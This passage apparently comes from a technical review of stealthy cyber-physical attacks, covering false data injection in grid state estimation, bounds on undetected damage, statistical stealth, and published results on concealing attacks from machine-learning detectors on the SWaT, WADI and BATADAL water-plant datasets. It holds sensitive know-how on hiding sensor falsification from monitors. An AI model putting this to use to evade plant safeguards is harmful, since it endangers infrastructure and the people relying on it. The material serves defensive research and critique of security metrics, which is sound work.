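where $a$ is the attacker's change to readings or commands. This is worst-case impact analysis. The answer comes in units of the process, such as metres of tank level, and not as a share of attempts. It fixes the undetected success rate J in only one case. If an attacker needs to hide 0.3 m of water and no undetected attack can hide more than 0.02 m, then J is zero for that goal, provided the equations are right. If the maximum is 0.5 m, J may be above zero, but the calculation doesn't give its value.

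### False data injection in a power grid

Grid operators estimate the state of their network, such as the voltages at its substations, from many meter readings. A common linear model is

$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $x$ is the state, $z$ the readings and $e$ the noise, and the matrix $H$ gives the effect of each part of the state on each reading. The operator's software chooses the estimate $\hat x$ that fits the readings best in the least-squares sense. A large residual, $z - H\hat x$, suggests a faulty meter.

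Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that this check has a blind spot. Suppose the attacker picks any vector $c$ and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The best-fitting estimate moves to $\hat x + c$, and the residual becomes

$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The attack leaves the residual unchanged, so no threshold on the residual can reveal it. This attack was named false data injection, and researchers now use the name for attacks that add false values to readings or commands.

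In the smallest example, two noise-free meters read the same quantity, and the estimate is their average. If the attacker adds 1 to both readings, the average rises by 1 and both readings still equal it. If the attacker adds 1 to only one reading, the average rises by 0.5, and the readings lie 0.5 above and 0.5 below it, which gives a residual of length $\sqrt{0.5^2+0.5^2} \approx 0.71$. The change (1, 1) is larger than (1, 0) and shifts the estimate twice as far, but its residual is zero.

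*A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System* (2010) uses this to define a security metric for each meter, which is the smallest number of meters that an attacker must corrupt to shift that meter's reading by one unit without changing the residual. The number is two in the example and one for a meter that no other meter can check. An attacker may need fewer break-ins than this number, because compromising one meter may give access to others. The metric also relies on a linearised model, which is accurate only for small changes, so a large $Hc$ can leave some residual in a real grid.

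### Strict and bounded stealth

The grid estimator treats each set of readings on its own. In most plants the present state depends on the past, and random disturbances blur both the process and the readings. Sui, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks*, model such a plant as

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $u_t$ the controller's commands, $y_t$ the readings, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ the noise. An estimator predicts each new set of readings, and the prediction error is the residual.

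Let $\Delta r_t$ be the residual under attack minus the residual that the same plant, with the same noise, would have had without the attack. An attack is strictly stealthy if $\Delta r_t = 0$ at all times. It has bounded stealth, which Sui and colleagues call "stealthy", if $\|\Delta r_t\|$ never exceeds some limit $\delta$. The tank attacker who falsified both the level and the inflow achieved strict stealth. The attacker who falsified only the level, by 5 mm more at each reading, achieved bounded stealth with $\delta$ = 5 mm.

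Sui and colleagues then ask when a stealthy attacker could destabilise the plant, meaning that the error in the estimated state can grow past any limit. A strictly stealthy attack can do this if and only if some non-zero attack signal produces no change at all in the residual. For bounded stealth, there must be a pattern of deviation in the plant's state, a vector $v$, that meets three conditions:

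1. The deviation doesn't die away, either by itself or with the help of actuators that the attacker controls. Mathematically, $v$ is an eigenvector of $A + B^aQ$ for some matrix $Q$, with an eigenvalue of size 1 or more, where $B^a$ describes the attacker's access to the actuators.
2. Only sensors that the attacker controls respond to the deviation.
3. The attacker can steer the estimation error into this pattern, starting from zero.

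None of these conditions depends on the limit $\delta$, so a stricter detector slows the attacker but can't make a vulnerable plant safe.

The water tank meets all three conditions when the attacker controls its only level sensor, because extra water stays in the tank until something removes it. Suppose the attacker increases the error in the reported level by 2 mm at each reading. The CUSUM test described earlier has an allowance of 2 mm, so its sum never rises if we ignore noise. The PLC closes the valve a little late each time the tank fills, and the error carries over to the next filling. With the flows used before, the water reaches the rim during the third filling, after about 27 minutes. At 1 mm per reading, it would take roughly twice as long.

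To test their conditions, Sui and colleagues simulated an object whose speed responds to commands and whose position changes with its speed. Sensors report both quantities. The result depended on what the attacker controlled:

| Attacker controls | Change in the residual | Error in the estimated state |
|---|---|---|
| The command and both sensors | None | Grows without limit |
| The position sensor | Stays within the limit | Grows without limit |
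| The speed sensor | Stays within the limit | Stays bounded |

A constant error in position can last forever, and only the position sensor would reveal it. A false speed implies a change in position that soon conflicts with the untouched position sensor's data. The two single-sensor attackers corrupt the same amount of data, so counting altered sensors, as some studies do to limit their attacks, would not distinguish them.

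### Limits on hidden damage

If an attacker can't destabilise the plant, the next step is to calculate how far off course an undetected attack could push it. Mo and Sinopoli analysed the estimation error that an attack can introduce without being caught by the chi-squared detector, which squares the residual and scales it by its normal spread (summarised in Marelli, Sui and colleagues, 2020, *Statistical Approach to Detection of Attacks for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*).

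Sui and colleagues give a general bound for plants that a stealthy attack can't destabilise. At every time $t$, the error $\Delta e_t$ that the attack adds to the estimated state satisfies

$$\|\Delta e_t\| \le \|R\|\,\delta,$$

where $\|R\|$ measures how much past changes in the residual can add up to. Hidden damage is therefore at most proportional to the stealth limit. A modified tank shows where the factor comes from. Suppose its outflow rises with the water level, so that any deviation shrinks by 10% between readings. Each 2 mm step that the attacker hides then fades over time, and the total error can't exceed

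$$2\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = \frac{2}{1-0.9} = 20\ \text{mm}.$$

In the original tank nothing fades, so the series becomes 2 + 2 + 2 + … and has no bound. A plant that corrects itself may therefore be fairly safe even with a mediocre detector. Sui and colleagues' bound held in simulated attacks on both the object described above and a simplified Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant.

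Engineers can also use such bounds to design a plant. In *Security Metrics of Networked Control Systems*, Murguia, Shames and colleagues (2018) propose two metrics of the potential impact of stealthy sensor attacks. They then redesign the controller and the monitor together to reduce that impact while maintaining the required performance in normal operation.

*Efficient Predictive Monitoring of Linear Time-Invariant Systems Under Stealthy Attacks* (2021) adds a measure called "time to unsafe", the shortest time in which an attacker could cause damage before detection. The method calculates it while the plant runs, from the set of states that a hidden attacker could have reached. In simulations of the Tennessee Eastman process, the method warned operators of slow attacks before damage was possible. Time to unsafe is a lower limit on the time to harm used in J(R). If it exceeds the interval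 between manual checks of the tank, those checks could reveal an attack that the detector missed.

### Stealth as statistical closeness

Bounded stealth doesn't directly give a probability of detection. Suppose the residual follows a bell curve in normal operation and 1% of readings trigger an alarm, half for being too high and half for being too low. If an attack shifts the residual by a tenth of its standard deviation, the alarm rate stays close to 1%. A shift of half a standard deviation doubles the rate to 2%, and a shift of one standard deviation raises it to 5.8%. All three attacks have bounded stealth, with different values of $\delta$.

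A statistical definition avoids choosing a particular detector. It compares the distribution of the data under attack, $P$, with the normal distribution, $Q$, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \int p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,dy,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, then limits every detector that works on the same data:

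$$P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{attack}) - P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{no attack}) \;\le\; \sqrt{D/2}.$$

A detector raises an alarm for some set of possible records. If the distributions of records with and without an attack are similar, the probability of an alarm is similar too. With a divergence of 0.02, the two probabilities differ by at most $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 0.1. No detector with a nominal alarm rate of 1% can therefore catch more than 11% of such attacks.

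The cap can be loose. For a single bell-shaped residual, a divergence of 0.02 corresponds to a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and the best possible test with a 1% nominal alarm rate would catch only 1.7% of these attacks. Divergences add up over independent readings, so 0.02 per reading becomes 2 after 100 readings. The cap is then 1, which no longer limits detection. Over a day of 8,640 readings, a simple average would almost certainly reveal the shift. Anyone claiming statistical stealth therefore needs to state how much data the defender may use.

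In *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) call an attack ε-stealthy if its detectability stays within a limit ε, and calculate how much such an attack can worsen the plant's state estimates. For one class of systems, they give an exact formula for the most damaging attack. For others, they give an attack that may not be the worst, so its damage is only a lower bound on the maximum. *Fundamental Stealthiness-Distortion Tradeoffs in Dynamical Systems under Injection Attacks* (2020) derives explicit formulas for the trade-off between KL divergence and distortion in linear systems with Gaussian noise.

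Some statistical definitions suit long attacks better than short ones. Marelli and colleagues point out that a defender sees only one record of the plant, so can't check whether an attack changed how likely each possible record was. They call an attack asymptotically stealthy if its effect on the data's statistics vanishes in the long-run average. By this definition every attack that ends is stealthy, including one that overflows a tank in ten minutes and then stops. Their practical detection method therefore uses a sliding window, and its confidence depends on the lengths of the window and the attack.

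### Optimal attacks against a likelihood test

Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems*, measure detectability by the expected log-likelihood ratio. This is the average strength of the evidence, over the whole attack, that the residuals came from an attacked plant rather than a normal one. It equals the KL divergence between the two sets of residuals, so the cap above applies. They call this quantity "stealthiness", although a higher value means the attack is easier to detect.

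The simulated attacker balances damage against detectability, with a weight $\lambda$ on damage and a penalty for interfering with the process. At $\lambda = 0$, the attacker does best by not attacking. As $\lambda$ rises, the attacks do more damage and become easier to detect. In a one-dimensional example, these attacks raised the operator's costs more than random noise or a sine wave did, and were harder to detect. Noise and sine waves are weak baselines, so the comparison shows that the optimisation works but not how capable a real attacker would be.

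The analysis separates attacks on the process from attacks on its sensors. If the attacker fixes the whole signal in advance and the process dynamics are constant, an attack on the sensors alone always changes the residual's statistics, but an attack on the process may not. This agrees with the position-sensor attack of Sui and colleagues, which made the error grow without limit but left a small trace. A trace can be too weak to find in practice, so "detectable" here doesn't mean that an operator would notice in time.

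Zhou and Hu show that if a chi-squared detector samples the residual at ever shorter intervals, it eventually measures only the size of the random fluctuations, which these attacks don't change. A likelihood test still responds to the drift that the attack adds. An attack that is stealthy against one test may therefore be detectable by another that uses the same readings.

Zhou and Hu also simulated the attacker and defender taking turns. In each round, the defender learned the previous attack in full and adjusted the controller to it, and then the attacker calculated a new attack. Both the size of the attacks and the operator's costs rose from round to round. The simulation was again small, and Zhou and Hu leave tests against a working likelihood-ratio detector to later work. The study therefore gives no detection rate at a stated nominal alarm rate, so J cannot be calculated from it.

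### When the noise is not Gaussian

Many of these results assume that the noise is Gaussian. If it has heavier tails, a threshold chosen on that assumption will raise too many false alarms. In *False Data-Injection Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Feng, Lan and Shang (2025) use distributionally robust optimisation to design a detector for noise with an unknown distribution. They collect noise samples and consider every distribution within a certain distance of the sampled one. Among the detectors that keep the false-alarm rate below a limit for all of these distributions, they look for the one that allows the least hidden damage.

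They tested it on a simulated system of three connected tanks with heavy-tailed noise, using 200 noise samples for the design and 200,000 time points for the test. The comparison was a likelihood-ratio detector designed for Gaussian noise:

| Intended limit on false alarms | Robust detector | Gaussian design |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.26% | 9.02% |
| 5% | 4.85% | 13.32% |
| 10% | 7.06% | 18.35% |
| 20% | 16.57% | 26.27% |

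With the false-alarm limit set at 5% and one sample every five seconds, the Gaussian design would flag about 2,300 samples on a normal day. The robust detector stayed within that limit but would still flag about 840, so a real plant would need a lower one.

Feng and colleagues measure potential damage by the size of an ellipsoid that contains every state a hidden attack could reach. In their simulation, the ellipsoid generally grew as they tightened the limit on false alarms, because a less sensitive detector leaves an attacker more room. The growth was not perfectly regular, which they attribute to an algorithm that can settle on a suboptimal design. Urbina and colleagues measured the same trade-off between false alarms and potential damage on physical equipment.

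Their damage figure also leaves out strictly stealthy attacks, which no choice of detector in this design could reveal. Such attacks exist here because the simulated attacker can falsify all three level sensors and both pump commands. The ellipsoid is a cautious estimate for attacks that leave some trace, but not an upper limit on the damage this attacker could do. For plants where the attacker can't affect every part of the residual, Feng and colleagues also offer a looser definition of stealth. It guarantees only that an attack has at least a 50% chance of avoiding the alarm if the noise is symmetric, which is probably a weaker guarantee than an operator would expect from the word "stealthy".

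### The output-to-output gain

Older security metrics often measure impact and detectability separately. One is the largest effect that an attack of a given energy can have on the plant, and another is the smallest effect it can have on the residual. The most damaging attack may not be the hardest to detect. The same problem arises when a study publishes its success rate and its undetected share without J.

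The output-to-output gain compares both effects of the same attack. Let $\|y_p\|^2$ be the total squared deviation, over the whole attack, of the quantities that the plant's owner cares about, and $\|y_r\|^2$ the total squared residual. In its simplest form the gain is the smallest number $\gamma$ for which

$$\|y_p\|^2 \le \gamma\,\|y_r\|^2$$

for every possible attack. If an attack counts as undetected while its total squared residual stays below $\delta$, its impact can't exceed $\gamma\delta$. (In this formula $\delta$ limits a sum over the whole attack, not each residual.)

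In the tank that corrects itself, a steady residual of 2 mm can accompany an error of up to 20 mm, so the squared gain is $(20/2)^2$, or 100. If the total squared residual must stay below 100 mm², the total squared error can't exceed 10,000 mm². An error of 10 mm at each of 100 readings reaches that limit, and so does an error of 100 mm at one reading. Overflow depends more on the highest level than on the total squared error, so engineers should choose a measure of impact that fits the harm they want to prevent.

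A strictly stealthy attack that does damage makes $\gamma$ infinite, because the residual is zero. *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems under Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2025) therefore also limits the attack's total energy to $E$. The worst-case impact then becomes

$$\min\;(\gamma\delta + \psi E),$$

where $\psi$ is a second gain, from the attack's energy to its impact. This can give a finite answer even for attacks that leave no residual, but the answer depends on $E$, a limit on the attacker that the plant's owner has to assume.

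*Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* (2021) favors the output-to-output gain because designing a detector with it improves detection only at frequencies where an attack could also do substantial damage. Designing with the older metrics may instead improve detection of disturbances that hardly affect the plant.

### How much a detector reduces the worst case

A worst-case damage figure alone doesn't show whether the detector helped, since some plants would suffer little damage without one. Gualandi and Papadopoulos divide the maximum impact with the detector by the maximum without it, and call the result the detector's transparency. A transparency of 100% means the detector doesn't reduce the maximum impact at all, while 10% means it cuts it by 90%.

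In their mass-on-a-spring simulation, transparency fell to 10% only when the CUSUM detector raised a false alarm at least once every 60 samples (three seconds). With more than 150 samples between false alarms, transparency was above 20%. They made each attack as long as the average interval between false alarms, so the attacks grew longer as the detector became less sensitive. These figures therefore combine the effects of the threshold and the attack length.

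Transparency can also improve without any reduction in damage. When Gualandi and Papadopoulos gave the simulated plant a stronger actuator, damage from the hidden attack soon levelled off because the detector limited it. Damage from the attack without a detector kept growing, so transparency kept falling, which counts as an improvement. A plant owner therefore needs to know the remaining damage in physical units as well as the transparency percentage.

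If false alarms are frequent, assuming that an attack must raise no alarms understates the worst-case damage. Of the two attacks described earlier, the one that raised no alarms moved the mass by 14.4 units, and the one that raised ten moved it by 15.45, about 7% more. The second figure may not be the maximum, because it comes from the only alarm pattern tried, and finding the best timing for the alarms is a much harder problem.

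### The assumptions behind a bound

Most of these bounds are only as accurate as the model of the plant. Feng and colleagues approximated their nonlinear tanks with a linear model around water levels of 10 cm and 8 cm. A successful attack would move the water away from those levels, so the model may be least accurate when an attack succeeds. The basic calculation of worst-case impact in *Security Metrics for Uncertain Interconnected Systems* requires exact knowledge of every matrix in the model, though the paper also covers plants with uncertain parts.

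*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025), a review of security metrics, describes one measure of the resources needed for a stealthy attack. The measure changes drastically when the plant's parameters change, so small errors in those parameters can matter a great deal. A plant judged secure by this measure could become insecure as a pump wears. The review also cites a version that depends only on which parts of the plant affect each other, not on exactly how strongly they do.

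The conditions of Sui and colleagues don't apply directly to a trained detector such as an autoencoder, whose error isn't a linear function of the readings. The cap based on KL divergence still holds because it covers any detector, but using it would require estimating the divergence between normal and attacked records from dozens of sensors. That takes a great deal of data, especially because neighbouring readings depend on each other.

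The assumptions about the attacker mostly have the opposite effect. Sui and colleagues, Zhou and Hu, Feng and colleagues, and Gualandi and Papadopoulos all give the attacker full knowledge of the plant model. A less informed attacker would usually do less hidden damage or raise more alarms, so the bounds overstate the threat from that attacker. But the bounds apply only to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, and someone who can do the damage before anyone responds has no reason to keep the residual small.

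A bound also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. Suppose a hidden attack could raise the water by 0.5 m in one plant and 0.3 m in another, and either rise would cause an overflow. The attacker needs an exact model and control of every sensor in the first plant, but only one poorly protected sensor in the second. The second plant is probably in more danger, even though its bound is lower. *Risk Assessment of Stealthy Attacks on Uncertain Control Systems* describes risk as a combination of impact and likelihood, and uses the maximum expected loss to allow for uncertainty about the plant. That expectation doesn't include the chance that somebody will attack or that they will gain control of the right sensors.

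## Recorded plant data: hiding an attack from the detector

A worst-case bound requires equations for the plant, and few people have accurate ones for a working treatment plant. Researchers can use recorded data instead. They train a detector on a dataset such as SWaT, which labels each row of readings "normal" or "attack", and count how many attack rows the detector flags. They then alter some of the reported values in those rows and run the detector again. If it flags fewer rows, the alteration has hidden part of the attack.

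Suppose the recording includes an hour in which someone forced the tank's inlet valve open until the water overflowed. The researcher might lower the reported levels so that they end at 0.7 m instead of 1.1 m, to see whether the alarm still sounds. The researcher doesn't repeat the attack on the real tank, so the study assumes that the water would have overflowed exactly as it did in the recording.

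These studies therefore count an attack as successful if the detector raises no alarm. This measures the undetected share U, which equals J only if every recorded attack did the intended harm. The labels don't guarantee that. In SWaT they mark when the attacks ran, so an attack that tried and failed to burst a pipe has the same label as one that overflowed a tank.

### Early results on BATADAL and WADI

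Erba and colleagues tested concealment on an autoencoder that flagged about 1% of normal rows. Without any concealment, it flagged 60% of the attack rows in BATADAL and 68% in WADI. They then altered those rows by replay, by a white-box attack, and by a black-box attack that learns only from the plant's normal traffic. The table shows the share of attack rows that the detector still flagged:

| Sensors the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
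|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| BATADAL, 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| BATADAL, 10 | 78% | 22% | 35% |
| BATADAL, 2 | 73% | 52% | 55% |
| WADI, all 82 | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| WADI, 30 | 89% | 7% | 45% |
| WADI, 10 | 65% | 8% | 32% |
| WADI, 4 | 44% | 12% | 27% |

Replay is the best method for an attacker who controls every sensor, and it requires no knowledge of the detector. When the attacker controls only 25 of BATADAL's 43 sensors, replay raises the share of attack rows the detector flags from 60% to 94%. The 95% mark mentioned earlier, below which replay raises more alarms than it prevents, fits BATADAL better than WADI. On WADI, replay lowered the share of attack rows flagged to 55% with 70 of the 82 sensors, and to 44% with four well-chosen ones.

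Controlling more sensors doesn't always help a black-box attacker. On WADI, the black-box attack hid more from the detector with four sensors than with thirty. Changing only some readings can make them inconsistent with the rest, and the result depends on which sensors the attacker controls as well as how many.

The smaller sensor sets are best cases for the attacker, because Erba and colleagues chose the sensors that the unrestricted attacks had changed most often. A more realistic intruder takes over one PLC and can alter only the sensors that report to it. Under this restriction, the detector flagged 12% of attack rows on WADI under the white-box attack and 36% under the black-box attack. On BATADAL it flagged 34% under both. When the black-box attacker was also limited to reading that PLC's sensors, the figures rose to 45% for WADI and 39% for BATADAL.

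All these percentages are calculated over rows, so we can't tell from them how many attacks were hidden. If WADI's 15 attacks were equally long, a figure of 7% could mean that the detector missed 14 of them entirely or that it raised an alarm during every one.

The black-box attack also worked on detectors it wasn't designed for. Erba and colleagues applied the same altered BATADAL readings to two other types of neural network, an LSTM (which carries a memory of earlier readings) and a convolutional network. With all 43 sensors altered, the share of attack rows flagged fell from 63% to 12% for the LSTM and from 67% to 18% for the convolutional network. With ten altered, the shares fell to 29% and 38%. All three detectors were trained on the same normal data and raise an alarm when their average squared error is too high, which probably makes it easier for an attack on one to work on the others.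 The result doesn't show that the attack would evade a detector built on a different principle.

The black-box attack on the BATADAL autoencoder worked almost as well with a quarter of the normal records as with all of them. The autoencoder flagged an average of 16% of attack rows when the attacker used a quarter of the records, compared with 14% when the attacker used the full set.

### Hiding a whole attack on SWaT

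*Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter standard, counting success per attack rather than per row. An attack succeeds only if the detector raises no alarm from the attack's start to its end. The detector used an LSTM to predict each sensor's next reading, summed the residuals over ten time steps, and raised an alarm if any sensor's sum was too large.

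They joined two pairs of back-to-back attacks, which reduced SWaT's 36 attacks to 34, and tested two versions of the detector:

| | Continuous sensors only | Sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Channels monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks detected without concealment | 24 of 34 | 29 of 34 |
| Detected attacks that concealment then hid | 23 | 27 |
| Average number of channels altered | 2.87 | 3.74 |
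| Hidden attacks that also evaded a retrained detector | 18 of 23 | 15 of 27 |

The published F1 scores and recall imply that only 5% to 7% of the samples these detectors flagged were false alarms, so the attacks evaded fairly accurate detectors. The success rates are uncertain because there were so few attacks. For 27 successes in 29 attacks, the 95% confidence interval is 78% to 98%.

If the attacker leaves unchanged the five attacks that the second detector already missed, 32 of 34 go unnoticed, and U is 94%. J is also 94% if every attack did its intended harm. If only half did, J is between 44% and 50%.

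The number of channels an attacker had to alter varied widely between attacks. In the version with continuous sensors only, hiding an attack that had triggered alarms on six or more channels required altering 5.63 channels on average, compared with 1.4 for the other attacks. One attack on a tank's water level had triggered alarms on four channels, but the attacker could hide it by falsifying one level sensor. The false reading changed the network's predictions for the other sensors, which brought their residuals below the thresholds too.

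Replay did much worse here than in the tests with full control. With 26 channels monitored, it required altering 10.26 channels on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker controlled only the continuous sensors, replay hid just two attacks because the replayed readings were inconsistent with the actuators.

Zizzo and colleagues gave the attacker the complete detector and an accurate forecast of the plant's behaviour during the attack, except for random sensor noise. They simulated this noise by giving the defender a copy of the data with added random errors that the attacker couldn't see. The noise caused all three failures, one in the first version and two in the second. Testing an alteration on the same file used to design it would miss such failures and overstate U.

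Many more attacks failed after the detector was retrained. The new detector had the same architecture, training data and threshold-setting procedure as the old one, yet it caught 12 of the 27 attacks that had evaded the old version with 26 channels. Alterations that brought the residuals just below the threshold were the most likely to fail. Erba and colleagues also found that their white-box attack stopped close to the threshold, while the black-box attack left a wider margin. An operator who retrains the detector or slightly lowers the threshold may therefore catch an attack that was optimised against the previous settings. An adaptive attacker would redo the optimisation, but would need access to the new detector.

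The figure of 3.74 out of 26 channels also depends on which channels the detector monitors. SWaT has 51 channels, but Zizzo and colleagues kept only flows, levels, pumps and valves because some chemical readings, such as water conductivity, drifted so far between the training and test periods that normal operation would have looked like an attack. Their result doesn't show how many more channels an attacker would have to falsify in a plant that also has reliable chemical alarms.

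### Fourteen detectors and one table

Ghosh and colleagues tested more types of detector than either earlier study. Their benchmark, FEVA-ICS, covers 14 detectors, ten on SWaT and four on BATADAL. Its main attack, CorrShift, shifts sensor readings by up to 1% of each sensor's range and leaves on/off actuators unchanged. They report each detector's accuracy (the share of all rows labelled correctly), precision (the share of flagged rows that were truly attacks) and recall, before and during the attack.

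CorrShift is designed both to conceal attacks and to cause alert fatigue. Accuracy falls when either goal succeeds, so low accuracy alone is not enough to tell which one did.

Some arithmetic separates them. Let $p$ be the share of attack rows in the data, $R$ the recall, and $F$ the share of normal rows that the detector flags. Then the accuracy is

$$A = pR + (1-p)(1-F), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F = 1-\frac{A-pR}{1-p}.$$

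For SWaT, $p$ is 0.1214. The last two columns below follow from this formula and do not appear in the paper:

| Detector (SWaT) | Accuracy under attack | Precision under attack | Recall under attack | Normal rows flagged, before | Normal rows flagged, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random forest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 2, support vector machine | 0.1214 | 0.1214 | 1 | 2.6% | 100% |
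| 3, naive Bayes | 0.5019 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 43% |
| 4, one-class support vector machine | 0.1240 | 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 86% |
| 6, neural network with smoothing filter | 0.6735 | 0.2690 | 0.9847 | 0.5% | 37% |

Detector 1 labelled every row wrongly, missing all the attacks and flagging all the normal data. In a control room, its alarm would sound throughout normal operation and stop only when an attack began. Operators who noticed this pattern could detect every attack without false alarms by treating silence as the warning.

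Detector 2 flagged every row, so its precision equals the share of attack rows. Concealment failed completely, since recall rose from 0.85 to 1. Ghosh and colleagues describe detectors 2 and 6 as the only ones that kept some robustness. Detector 2 did resist concealment, but an alarm that is always on is of no use to an operator. Detector 3 missed every attack, yet its accuracy was four times that of detector 2.

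An attacker who wants stealth would avoid most of the false alarms by leaving the normal rows alone, so the recall column is the best evidence on concealment. Under CorrShift, ten of the 14 detectors had a recall of 0.0001 or less, so an alteration of at most 1% hid practically all the attack rows from them. This is stronger than the partial concealment on BATADAL and WADI in the earlier tests. But the attacker here could alter all the sensors and watch the detector's response to trial inputs, and in a live plant each trial might raise an alarm.

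Three of the four BATADAL detectors also performed poorly before the attack, flagging between 19% and 30% of normal rows by the same calculation. Few operators would keep such a detector running, so evading it is weak evidence of risk to a real plant.

Accuracy also distorts comparisons between attacks. Ghosh and colleagues designed six other attacks on a substitute model and transferred them to detector 1. Accuracy under these attacks ranged from 0.45 to 0.71, but recall stayed between 0.7085 and 0.7120. The attacks therefore hid almost equally many attack rows and differed mainly in how many false alarms they caused. This may be because they could change normal rows a hundred times as much as attack rows.

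A similar problem affects one of the transfer results. Ghosh and colleagues tested examples made for one detector on another. In three of four pairs, the CorrShift examples transferred at rates between 74% and 96%. In the fourth pair the rate was only 12.14%, which they attribute to the detectors' different treatment of time. But 12.14% is also the share of attack rows in SWaT, and examples from a second attack method produced the same figure. If the rate counts wrong labels, a target detector that labelled every row normal would produce this result. It would miss all the attacks and raise no false alarms, which is the best possible outcome for a stealthy attacker. Confirming this interpretation would require the recall for that pair as well as the published rate.

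The benchmark includes two detectors trained partly on altered examples, a common defence called adversarial training. This made the naive Bayes model on SWaT worse, as its recall under attack stayed at zero and the share of normal rows it flagged rose from 43% to 100%. For a decision tree on BATADAL, recall under attack rose from 0 to 0.37, but it still flagged about 75% of normal rows.

### When altered data are believable

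An alteration that evades one detector may still trigger a simpler check that the study didn't include. Such a check could catch a reading outside the sensor's range, a sudden jump, or a level that disagrees with the flow meters. Researchers call altered data valid if they avoid these inconsistencies.

CorrShift addresses all three. It keeps readings within their ranges, holds each shift constant for 60 rows at a time on SWaT, and moves sensors together according to their past correlations. The tank's level normally varies between 0.5 m and 0.8 m, so a shift of 1% of that range is 3 mm. While the shift stays constant, the reported level rises at the true rate. A 1% change in a flow reading of up to 4 litres a second would alter the expected rise by 0.2 mm per reading, so the mass balance still nearly holds. The attack is easiest to detect at the boundary between two blocks of rows. If the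 level shift changes there from +3 mm to −3 mm, the residual is 6 mm for one reading, equal to the illustrative stateless threshold used earlier.

Ghosh and colleagues chose correlations because they had no full model of the plant. A correlation is weaker than a physical law. For example, inflow and level may rise together on most days, but calculating by how much requires the mass balance.

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, make validity part of the success rate:

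$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{the label is wrong and all constraints hold}\bigr].$$

If a plant used these constraints as a second detector, this would be the joint rate J for a wrong label and no alarm from that detector. For SWaT and WADI, Nishad and colleagues learned the constraint from normal data by looking for a weighted sum of the readings that stays close to zero in normal operation, as the difference between two meters on the same pipe would. An altered record violates the constraint if this sum is more than one standard deviation above its normal average. If the sum follows a bell curve, about 16% of normal records also exceed that limit. Such a strict limit makes the attack harder, but it would cause too many false alarms for a control room to use.

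The main attack by Nishad and colleagues adds the same change to every record, but they applied it only to normal records, where a wrong label is a false alarm. On records the attack hadn't seen before, it succeeded in 49.6% of cases on SWaT and 12.2% on WADI, while an older method that ignores the constraints succeeded in none. These rates measure the ability to cause alert fatigue, not concealment, so they aren't comparable with the results for the hidden attacks of Zizzo and colleagues.

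They also tested changes tailored to individual records. Within 300 search steps, these succeeded in 91.2% of cases on SWaT and 25.6% on WADI, compared with 32.8% and 1.0% for a standard method that ignores the constraints. An evolutionary search that respects the constraints succeeded in only 3.8% of cases on WADI at first, but reached 28.0% with more steps and a tenfold larger set of candidates. A low success rate under constraints may therefore mean only that the researchers stopped the search early.

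A learned weighted sum may not correspond to any physical law. In *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026) used relations with a clearer physical meaning, such as the mass balance of a tank or the rule that a stopped pump passes no water. They wanted to keep falsified records out of the training data for a detector that several plants train together, but they also measured how many attacks the relations detect. Nine relations detected 20 of 35 SWaT attacks, and a set of five detected 12. They cite an audit by Cho and colleagues in which relations extracted from the data flagged 13 to 16 of 36 attacks.

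The 15 attacks that broke none of the nine relations already look physically consistent, so checking those relations would not make them harder to hide. To hide the other 20, an attacker has to repair the broken relation as well as fool the trained detector, which may require control of additional meters. Neither Erba and colleagues nor Zizzo and colleagues ran a separate check of this kind, so the small numbers of altered sensors they report apply to plants where the trained detector is the only safeguard. An attacker might have to alter more sensors in a plant that also checks mass balances.

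Nijsse and colleagues also tested an attacker who adjusts the false training records until they satisfy all nine relations. The relations still prevented 78% of the loss in detection that the attacker would otherwise have caused (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%). This result is about corrupted training data, so the percentage doesn't apply to hiding an attack from the detector. But it suggests that physical relations can restrict an attacker who knows them.

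Valid data must also still contain the attack. If the recorded attack forced a pump on or off, the researcher can preserve it by leaving the actuator data unchanged, as Ghosh and colleagues do. But the datasets also include attacks that consisted of false sensor readings. If the researcher replaces the reading that misled the PLC with a harmless one, the detector may raise no alarm because the data no longer contain an attack. A 1% shift is unlikely to remove an attack, but Erba and colleagues allow replacement by any value in the sensor's normal range, which could remove it if the altered reading also reached the PLC.

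### What a recording leaves out

How far the recording can be trusted depends on whether the altered reading reaches the PLC. Erba and colleagues place the attacker between the PLCs and the supervisory computer, and Zizzo and colleagues let the attacker falsify the data sent to the detector. In both cases the PLC still acts on the recorded readings, so the water would behave much as it did in the recording. It is then reasonable to assume that the harm is unchanged, at least until an operator sees the false display and intervenes.

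Ghosh and colleagues place the attacker between the sensors and the PLCs, where the PLC would act on the altered values, but the recording can't include that reaction. With a 3 mm shift, this makes little difference because the tank's valve would close only about three seconds early or late. But if an attacker concealed a leak by holding the reported level at 0.7 m, the PLC would never receive the 0.8 m reading at which it closes the valve, and every later row in the recording would no longer match how the plant would have behaved. A high undetected share from such data could therefore overstate or understate the attack's stealth, depending on whether the controller's reaction would have made the attack more visible.

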